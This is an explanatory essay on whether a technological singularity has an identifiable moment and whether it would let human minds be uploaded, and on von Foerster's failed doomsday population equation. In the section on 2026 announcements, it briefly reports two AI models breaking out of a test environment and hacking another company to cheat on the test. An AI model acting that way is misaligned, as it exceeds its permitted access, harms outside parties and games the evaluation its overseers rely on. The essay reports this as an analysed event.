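# Can the Moment of a Technological Singularity Be Identified, and Would It Allow Human Persons to Be Reproduced in Machines?

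## The two questions and the ideas behind them

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, outruns human prediction or control. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function here is the rate of progress. The best-known prediction is from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who expects the singularity in 2045 and expects people to merge with their machines when it comes.

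That prediction raises two questions. Can anyone identify the moment of a singularity, either by working out its date in advance or by recognising it when it happens? And would a singularity let human persons continue in machines, with artificial hardware doing the work that neurons do now? The questions seem to have little to do with each other, since the first concerns the shape of a growth process and the second concerns brains, consciousness and identity, much of which philosophers considered long before computers existed.

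Kurzweil's prediction connects the two questions because he expects superhuman machines to give people the means of merging with them. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a review of his 2024 book, quotes him as saying that around 2045 people "aided by superhuman AI" will engineer brain–computer interfaces that add layers of cloud-based virtual neurons to the neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain). In the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI passes human level by the end of this decade and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 people can connect their brains to it directly. The summary uses the name "the Singularity" only for this last development.

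This usage makes merging part of what "singularity" means, so nobody using it can sensibly ask whether a singularity would lead to merging. Defining the singularity by what happens to technology, and treating the merger as a separate claim, keeps the question open.

Merging also isn't the same as reproducing a person. When Kurzweil explained the 2045 date in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described a brain connected to the cloud through an interface, so that thoughts appear in the mind instead of coming through a phone. That person still has a brain, and presumably still dies with it. In *Immortality through AI?*, a critique of Kurzweil from the standpoint of Islamic philosophy, Muhammad Faruque (2026) sets out the longer route from there to a person in a machine. The artificial part of the mind grows until it outpaces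 the biological part by thousands of times, and since Kurzweil takes a person to be a pattern of information, the pattern can eventually do without the biology. The 2045 date applies only to the merger, and the accompanying prediction that people might one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium is looser.

### Where the idea came from

The word first turns up in an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The phrasing is Ulam's summary and not a quotation from von Neumann. It takes up one sentence, with no date for the conversation and no mention of intelligent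 machines. (In mathematics an *essential* singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every value over and over, so that it settles toward nothing, not even infinity. Whether the two men meant anything so exact, Ulam doesn't say.)

The idea of intelligent machines had a separate origin. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this, which he developed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) into the argument still used today.

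Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied a step that Good skipped. A machine smarter than any human can design something smarter than humans can design. If humans designed the machine itself, then it can design something smarter than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

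The argument doesn't settle how large the steps are. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on never add up to more than 20, so an endless chain of ever-better machines might still not get very far. Good himself thought the steps would be big. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the design. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems run on artificial neural networks. He said the machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it were docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition people often drop when they quote him.

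A second argument concerns speed. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that machines as capable as human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, within which the speed passes every finite limit. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed could still increase a lot. The speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, so machines could get faster without getting cleverer.

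Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with superhumanly intelligent machines. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he marks an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The version that became widely known was a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that talk, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He listed four ways to get it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might do the same. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists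 might improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The idea of merging people with machines was part of thinking about the singularity well before Kurzweil's famous books, but it had a different role. Vinge saw the merger as one possible cause of the singularity, and thought it was probably easier than building an AI from scratch. Kurzweil made it the outcome. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human abilities by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045 as the date of the singularity, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. The predicted gain in human intelligence has been less consistent. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he predicted a billionfold increase, while Penguin's summary of the 2024 book says a millionfold.

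By late 2026 people disagreed about whether the singularity lay ahead or had already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that it was under way. In September *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian news site itmania.hu, reported that Kurzweil still held to his date of 2029 and to a merger by 2045. In October the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reposted his sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. These claims can't all be right if they describe the same thing, but they may not, since the word "singularity" has several senses.

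### The basic terms

An *intelligence explosion* is Good's process, in which machines build machines that are better at designing machines, which then build still better ones. It would lead to *superintelligence*, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. As a rough yardstick, Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. For the explosion argument he measures intelligence only by behaviour, so a superintelligence in this sense would transform the world even if it had no inner life.

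A *substrate* is the physical material in which a process runs. An abacus and a pocket calculator can do the same sum in different substrates. According to the thesis of *substrate independence*, minds are similar in that they depend on how their parts are organised rather than on the material, so silicon could replace neurons without loss. Vinge reported that participants in a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, though he admitted that they were not a sceptical group, since the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

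A *bio-digital interface* is any device that passes signals between living tissue and a computer, and a brain–computer interface is one that connects to the brain. In 1993, Vinge thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would already be of great use to people disabled by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, he thought, but it would need an enormous number of very precisely placed electrodes.

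An interface leaves the brain in place, while *whole brain emulation* replaces it with a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how that particular brain works. *Uploading* means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer, and emulation is the usual proposal for doing it. An emulation of Ann's brain is a model that behaves like her brain. Calling it an upload of Ann adds the claim that her mind has also been moved or copied, and whether that is true depends on what a person is.

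Chalmers distinguishes several forms of uploading, and the differences turn out to matter a great deal:

- Destructive uploading destroys the original brain: technicians freeze it, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a simulation.
- Gradual uploading swaps small parts of a working brain for artificial ones: a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place, and moves on to the next until none remain.
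- Nondestructive uploading leaves the original intact: a scanner far finer than any present MRI machine records the living brain in detail, and the person walks out of the clinic while a copy starts up inside a computer.
- Reconstructive uploading works from records: a superintelligence rebuilds Einstein from his writings, recordings, medical data and what other people said about him.

These categories overlap. The robots in the gradual case destroy the brain, as slicing does, but one cell at a time, and Chalmers notes that a version of the same technique could in principle leave the neurons intact. Kurzweil's views show why the method matters. According to Faruque, he regards a digital copy made alongside a living original as a different individual, "You 2", but thinks that a person survives gradual replacement, even though the resulting digital brain is functionally identical to You 2.

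### Four claims in one

The prediction that a singularity is coming and that people will then continue in machines bundles together four claims:

1. The singularity has an identifiable moment.
2. It is near.
3. It is possible to reproduce persons in machines.
4. A singularity would make this happen.

Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

A singularity could come soon and move human persons into machines without happening at an identifiable moment. Vinge observed that the amplification of human intelligence by computers "is proceeding very naturally", mostly without its developers recognising it for what it is. If this continued through the 2030s, with interfaces becoming a little more intimate and human–machine teams a little cleverer each year, until people lived mainly in hardware, nobody could name the day the singularity happened. Historians might place it in the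 2030s, as they place the Industrial Revolution around 1800.

The claim that the singularity is near could also be false even if the other claims are true. In 2010, before the present boom, Chalmers defended the argument for an intelligence explosion on a timescale of "within centuries". He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and would have been surprised to see it before about 2040. That timescale looks slow now, but the argument doesn't depend on a particular date. An explosion in 2300 could be abrupt and unmistakable, and the machines could upload everybody then alive. This would not help Kurzweil's present readers unless someone had preserved their brains or reconstruction from records works.

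Now suppose that consciousness is essentially biological, a view Chalmers associates with the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle. The explosion could still arrive in, say, 2035, on a date everyone remembers, because it requires only intelligent behaviour. Superintelligent machines could then scan any brain and build a perfect working model of it. The model would talk like the original but would not be conscious. In this case the fourth claim holds only as the conditional that a singularity would get persons into machines if anything could.

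The conditional can also be false. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, life alongside them as inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Uploading is a form of integration. An intelligence explosion could be dated precisely to 2035 and be followed by human extinction in 2036, leaving no one to upload even though uploading was feasible. Or the machines might be able to upload people but have no interest in doing so.

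Human persons might even be reproduced in machines before the singularity. Chalmers points out that people could first create greater-than-human intelligence by emulating human brains and then enhancing them. In that case, the reproduction of persons would bring about the singularity, and a person hoping to live on in a machine would not need to wait for the explosion.

The full prediction is therefore much less likely than any of its parts. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance, and each of the three later claims a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 24 per cent chance.

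## What would count as the moment of the singularity

To identify the moment of the singularity, we must first decide what would mark it, and people have used the word for quite different events. Chalmers distinguishes three senses. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he treats as the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite at a definite time.

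Yudkowsky (2007) sorts the believers instead, into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a stronger one:

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, from which people can predict fairly precisely when something like AI will arrive.
- Event horizon (Vinge). Minds better than human ones will make a future that differs in kind from anything before it. The stronger claim is that this future is completely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good.
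- Intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter still. The stronger claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so that intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argues that the schools' core claims support each other but their stronger claims conflict. Someone who extends the present trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that the world after that arrival is predictable and that research goes no faster once those machines are doing it. So a date calculated from one school's assumptions can't simply be used as the date of another school's event.

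The accelerating-change school is the least useful for identifying a moment, because an exponential curve has no special point. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by the same factor in every twenty-year period, and the graph of each period has the same shape once rescaled. A follower of this school has to pick a level on the curve and call that the singularity. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts slowing down. That would be a real moment, though people could recognise it only after the slowdown. Yudkowsky objects that nothing interesting follows from this definition.

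### Machines pass people one task at a time

The obvious marker of an intelligence explosion is a machine that surpasses people in ability. Chalmers sets three thresholds: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence. These thresholds presuppose that every system can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, which he admits someone might deny.

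Computers surpass people at different tasks at different times, so the date of the singularity depends on which tasks count. They passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. If the earliest crossing counts, the singularity had happened by the 1940s. I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires surpassing people at every intellectual task, so a machine that had transformed the world economy but still told mediocre jokes wouldn't qualify. An average would depend on how much weight each task gets, which Good didn't specify.

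His argument offers a better answer than his definition does. The explosion depends on one ability, designing machines, so the threshold that matters is the point at which AI systems can produce better successors without human help. But designing machines also involves several jobs. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improving its own software, AI improving chip technology, and AI improving the production of chips. They will probably be automated in that order. Delays are shortest in the software loop and longest in chip production, because new factories take so long to build. Software improvements alone might be enough for an explosion, or they might peter out until the other loops are also automated. Nobody could be sure which of these had begun on the day the software loop closed.

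Even the software loop needn't close on a particular day. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) listed three jobs that humans still did at the leading laboratories: choosing the research goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. Humans could hand over each job to AI gradually, and in different years.

### A horizon depends on who is looking

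Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". The blogger Elias objects that people discard models all the time, for instance when they find a more accurate one. Vinge's moment would have to involve a more general failure of prediction, and it isn't clear whose predictions should count.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But even a beginner who can't foresee a single move can predict with great confidence that he will lose, so what is predictable depends on the question as well as on the predictor. A medieval farmer could perhaps have predicted that people today would still eat and quarrel, but almost nothing else about the present world. If forecasters could once see thirty years ahead and can now see only five, their horizon has moved closer, but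 they haven't crossed it. To identify a moment of singularity, someone would have to choose how close the horizon must get.

"Event horizon" can also mean a point of no return. In physics, nothing that has crossed the event horizon of a black hole can get out, yet a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing at the crossing. If the singularity has a point of no return, people might also pass it without noticing. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, suggests that people may already have passed it, because governments would find it very hard to stop the development of faster computers. He adds that whether they have depends partly on how much free will one attributes to people and societies. A spaceship near a black hole might be able to escape in principle but still be doomed because its engines are too weak.

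Elias thinks that technology is already beyond human control in this sense, and proposes a different test, which is whether technology would keep running and improving if every human vanished tomorrow. At present, data centres would rust and factories would stop. This test is much clearer than unpredictability, and people could apply it piece by piece by checking which power stations and chip factories still need staff.

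### Nothing physical reaches infinity

The strict sense of "singularity" gives an exact time, but no event corresponds to it. Infinite values are physically impossible, so the process must stop before the time at which the equation reaches one.

Growth might stop only just before the equation reaches infinity. In the speed explosion described earlier, speed becomes infinite at four years. If physical limits stopped growth after five doublings, the machines would reach their maximum speed about six weeks before that date. After twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, they would reach it about two minutes before. The predicted date of infinite speed could therefore still tell us roughly when the machines reach their limit, provided that growth follows the equation nearly to the end.

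Hutter raises a deeper problem, which is that intelligence may become infinite only because of the scale used to measure it. Suppose that a chess program's intelligence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and that at time *t* the best program has intelligence *t*. At time 1 it plays perfectly, without any explosion in intelligence. Now measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score. Programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score at time 1 is infinite, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998. But he allows that a tiny advantage might decide who survives among near-perfect competitors, as a split second can decide a race. Anyone who predicts that intelligence will become infinite on some date therefore also has to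 justify the scale they use.

### What insiders and outsiders would see

In his main argument, Hutter imagines a society of intelligent software running on computers whose power keeps growing. The observers are either insiders (the software minds) or outsiders (ordinary humans watching at their usual speed).

Suppose first that the computers use a fixed amount of matter and become ever more efficient. The outsiders see the society speed up, and for a while they can record it and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their equipment can't keep up, and they can monitor only coarse physical properties. What they observe may look like noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. If the computers instead spread outwards, using more and more matter, the outsiders have to compete with them for resources and may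 not survive long enough to study them.

The insiders' experience depends on how the society uses the extra power. If it speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change within their world, because every clock there speeds up too. If they could observe the outside world, they would see humans slow down. If they ran a thousand times faster, one outside day would last them almost three years, and if their speed rose towards infinity at a finite date, the outside universe would seem to slow to a stop. If the society instead uses the extra power to run more minds, no individual becomes cleverer, although the society as a whole might.

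Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion *might* be unobservable, though outsiders would see faster thinking and possibly greater intelligence up to a point. He also calls his scenarios caricatures of what would probably be a mixed society. His argument is therefore much stronger against observing the climax than against observing the start. Outsiders could write down the date on which they could no longer follow the recordings. Insiders who could see an outside clock could compare it with their own and measure the acceleration exactly. The two groups would then have different dates for different events, and neither date would show that intelligence, as opposed to speed, had exploded.

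### Hard to know, or nothing exact to know

Ulam gave no date for his conversation with von Neumann. The two men still had it on some particular day, and a diary could reveal which. Now ask on which day von Neumann stopped being young. A complete record of his life wouldn't settle that, because "young" has no exact boundary. The date of the conversation is unknown, whereas the end of his youth is vague. (Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words do have exact boundaries that nobody can know. Even on that view, a better diary wouldn't help.)

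The moment of a singularity could go unnoticed, or there might be no exact moment. Vinge expected that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". In that case, the exact moment might be the start of a particular training run, and investigators might identify it later from the logs. But if laboratories handed research over to machines one job at a time for five years, there would be no exact moment to find, even with complete logs from every laboratory.

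The industrial revolution was mostly of the vague kind. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the agricultural era and has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial one. That is a rise in annual growth from less than 0.1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent, but it took generations, and in any one year at the beginning a good or bad harvest would have hidden it. The phrase "industrial revolution" became popular in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on it appeared in 1884, more than a century after James Watt patented his steam engine. Historians still argue about when it began, but they agree that it was before 1900, since a vague event can have firm outer limits.

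### The announcements of 2026

Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived or nearly had. One of the first was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. In January, LaPresse (2026) reported him as saying "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon because there was no way back. Later that month, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), he told an audience in Davos that AI "smarter than any human" might come by the end of the year, and by 2027 at the latest. The two statements are consistent if the singularity is a point of no return, but not if it is the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

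His other remarks suggest other criteria. At the end of January, after AI agents had begun chatting on their own social network, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying the world was in the "very early stages of the singularity" and adding that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By July, Axios reported, his reason was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". On 22 November, according to a news report reposted on an internet forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*), he cited both a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and the arrival of "unequivocal super intelligence". His record with dates is also poor. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

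Sam Altman of OpenAI has made three statements about the singularity that, if they refer to a single moment, are in reverse order. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In a podcast released in late July 2026, he said "We are now, like, in the singularity". On 6 December, in another podcast, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

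Altman's three phrases make more sense as statements about different things. The 2025 essay can't be referring to Vinge's horizon, because it predicts new insights from AI in 2026 and perhaps capable robots in 2027. It describes a singularity that happens "bit by bit" along one smooth curve, which is the accelerating-change view expressed in the event-horizon school's terms. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the July threshold as AI that can improve itself, but the remarks it quotes from Altman contain no such test. In December he came closer to giving one. He said the next models would invent things that had been impossible to invent, and APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports him saying that history was no longer a reliable guide. He also described full recursive self-improvement, in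 which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself, as a button that nobody had yet pushed. In Chalmers's core sense, then, "on the eve" is the only one of Altman's three phrases that fits his account.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that people were at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". An era is not a single moment, and its beginning may be vague. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes Hassabis's much sharper test for AGI, which is to give an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and see whether it can work out unaided what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term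 "the AI exponential", according to Axios.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term. He went through the definitions, including loss of control, a merger with machines, an unforeseeable future and Good's ultraintelligence, and argued that the world met none of them. He doubts there will ever be a single moment, because intelligence has many dimensions.

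Whether an event counts as the singularity depends on the definition. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), counted escape from control as one part of a singularity. The other part was AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He said this hadn't happened at all, because the models were pursuing a task humans had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

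### Three ways to identify a moment

The simplest way to identify the moment is to choose a test and call the day a machine first passes it the singularity. Hassabis's Einstein test could serve, and other laboratories could check the date if they could keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. Choosing a test makes a vague word exact, but it doesn't make that day important, because a machine might pass the Einstein test years before or after AI research runs without people.

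Another way to identify the moment is to wait and look back. Hassabis seems to have this in mind when he says, as reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), that in ten years "we'll realize that we were standing in the foothills". Historians can see which developments led to something and which fizzled, which nobody could have seen on the day the software loop closed. They would probably settle on a period rather than a moment, as they did for the industrial revolution. The method also requires historians who survive and can still understand what happened, and Hutter's outsiders may not.

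The last way is to measure the singularity as it happens. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that it has no agreed measurable threshold, so observers would have to stipulate one, for example that the explosion starts when AI does nine-tenths of AI research unaided and progress speeds up as a result. They would have to set the figure beforehand so that they could not choose one afterwards to suit whatever they wanted to announce. They would also need measurements from before the explosion, because a laboratory that started measuring halfway through would have no normal rate of progress for comparison.

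## Fitting growth curves to find a date

A singularity can't be measured until it happens. To predict its date, one can fit an equation to past growth and calculate when the equation reaches infinity. Many growth equations never reach it, but the speed explosion does after 4 years, because its first doubling takes 2 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Showing that AI is doubling in ability faster and faster doesn't establish that there is a date by which it will have doubled infinitely many times. If every doubling took 2 years, growth would be exponential and there would be no such date, since a thousand doublings would take 2,000 years. There may still be no such date if the doublings get shorter. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 2/*n* years, so that the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ of a year, ½ a year and so on. Growth is then super-exponential, but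 the total time, 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …), eventually passes every number, so ability is still finite on every date. If the first doubling instead takes 2 years and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, they all fit into 20 years.

### Why a hyperbola has a date

Exponential growth follows the equation dN/dt = rN, where N is the size of whatever is growing and r is a fixed percentage rate, as with money in a savings account. The simplest equation with a finite date has a square in it:

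dN/dt = aN²

The percentage growth rate is now aN, so a population that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. To solve the equation, divide both sides by N². The left side is then minus the rate of change of 1/N, which gives

d(1/N)/dt = −a

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and it must eventually hit zero. Call the date when it does t\*. Before that date 1/N = a(t\* − t), and therefore

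N = 1/(a(t\* − t))

This curve is a hyperbola, and t\* is its finite-time singularity. N doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. The speed explosion follows the same rule. If the speed starts at 1 and t\* is at 4 years, the formula 4/(4 − t) gives a speed of 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half.

Any power above 1 gives a finite date, not just 2, but the date depends heavily on the power. Something that starts out growing at 1 per cent a year reaches infinity after 100 years with a power of 2, after 1,000 years with a power of 1.1 and after 10,000 years with a power of 1.01. A power of exactly 1 is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, but over a few decades of noisy data it would look the same as a power of 1.01.

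### The doomsday equation

The most famous date calculated this way was Friday 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

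The standard model in biology was that growth slows down as a population gets bigger, because its members compete for food and space. This worked well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that it might fail for creatures that communicate. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then have better technology and better living conditions, so its percentage growth rate would rise instead of falling. They assumed that the rate was proportional to N raised to the power 1/k, and solved the equation to get

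N = K/(t\* − t)^k

With k = 1 this is the hyperbola above. To find the three unknowns, they collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit gave t\* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, which is good for such patchy data.

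Von Foerster chose the exact day, Friday, November 13, 2026, as a joke. The decimal in 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but a margin of 5.5 years either way runs from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that he searched the middle of that range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

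A more serious argument in the paper was that the predicted date was stable. Charlemagne, with the population data he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, von Foerster and colleagues said, they had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. This makes the extrapolation sound much smaller than it was, because in that extra 4 per cent of time the population had to grow from 3 billion to infinity, after taking nearly two thousand years to reach 3 billion from a few hundred million.

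Annoyed demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so from the middle of 2025 on, doublings would have to take less than nine months. The formula also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues ran it backwards for fun and found that it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

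### How the prediction did

Working out the formula for the start of various years gives the figures below, next to rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but the formula did quite well for about thirty years, and where it missed, it was too low. *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-up articles compiled by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), thinks that the formula's accuracy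 began to falter only around 1993. It then failed badly, and by the start of 2025 it was giving nearly twelve times the actual population. The margin of error allows a date as late as 2032, but even with that date the formula would put the current population at about 33 billion, four times the real figure.

The end of the trend was visible in the population growth rate long before it was visible in the total. On the hyperbola, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent, had dropped below 2 per cent by 1990 and is now under 1 per cent. The formula still gave a good total in 1990 because the population had risen above the curve in the 1960s and 1970s, and the curve took twenty years to catch up. People who use such curves to date an AI singularity face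 the same difficulty, since a curve can go on matching the data for decades after the underlying process has changed.

### What broke

People started having fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who spoke to Gibbs, says von Foerster hadn't allowed for that choice. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper. Its last page argues that people should control their numbers with a "peoplo-stat" (a thermostat for population), which then meant roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, so the proposed cut more or less happened, though nobody built a worldwide control mechanism.

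It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant any of this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says he was making a tongue-in-cheek point that it is hopeless to assume the rules of the past will continue. On this reading, the forecast's failure would have pleased him. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archive and is less sure, partly because von Foerster kept up the act so well that he confused himself. When *Science* sent him a joke letter about the article, he mistook it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute.

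For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke from the 1960s on, as birth rates fell around the world and extra wealth no longer led to extra children. People kept having ideas, but population growth was no longer speeding up, so it no longer accelerated the growth of ideas.

The failed population forecast matters for the singularity because AI could restore the loop by a different route. A company with more money can run more machine researchers without waiting twenty years for people to grow up. Whether this would produce hyperbolic growth depends on how hard new ideas are to find. The old population data can't settle that, because they come from a loop that depended on human births, so it has to be studied with models of AI research.

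### Better data, other dates

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line, so he plotted 1/N against time to find where the line would reach zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, they lie above that line. He largely confirms von Foerster's curve but finds that the population has now departed from it.

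Yakovenko also finds that the population has followed the curve that leads to 2030 only since about 1700. Until about 3000 BCE it grew roughly exponentially, and so slowly that it took about three thousand years to triple. From then until about 1700 growth accelerated along a different curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels.

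This undermines the argument that the date was stable. Using Yakovenko's estimates and his curve for her period, Elizabeth I would have put doomsday in 3130, more than a thousand years after von Foerster's date. In an article that Slashdot quotes, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". Three centuries of coal and oil use seem to be such circumstances.

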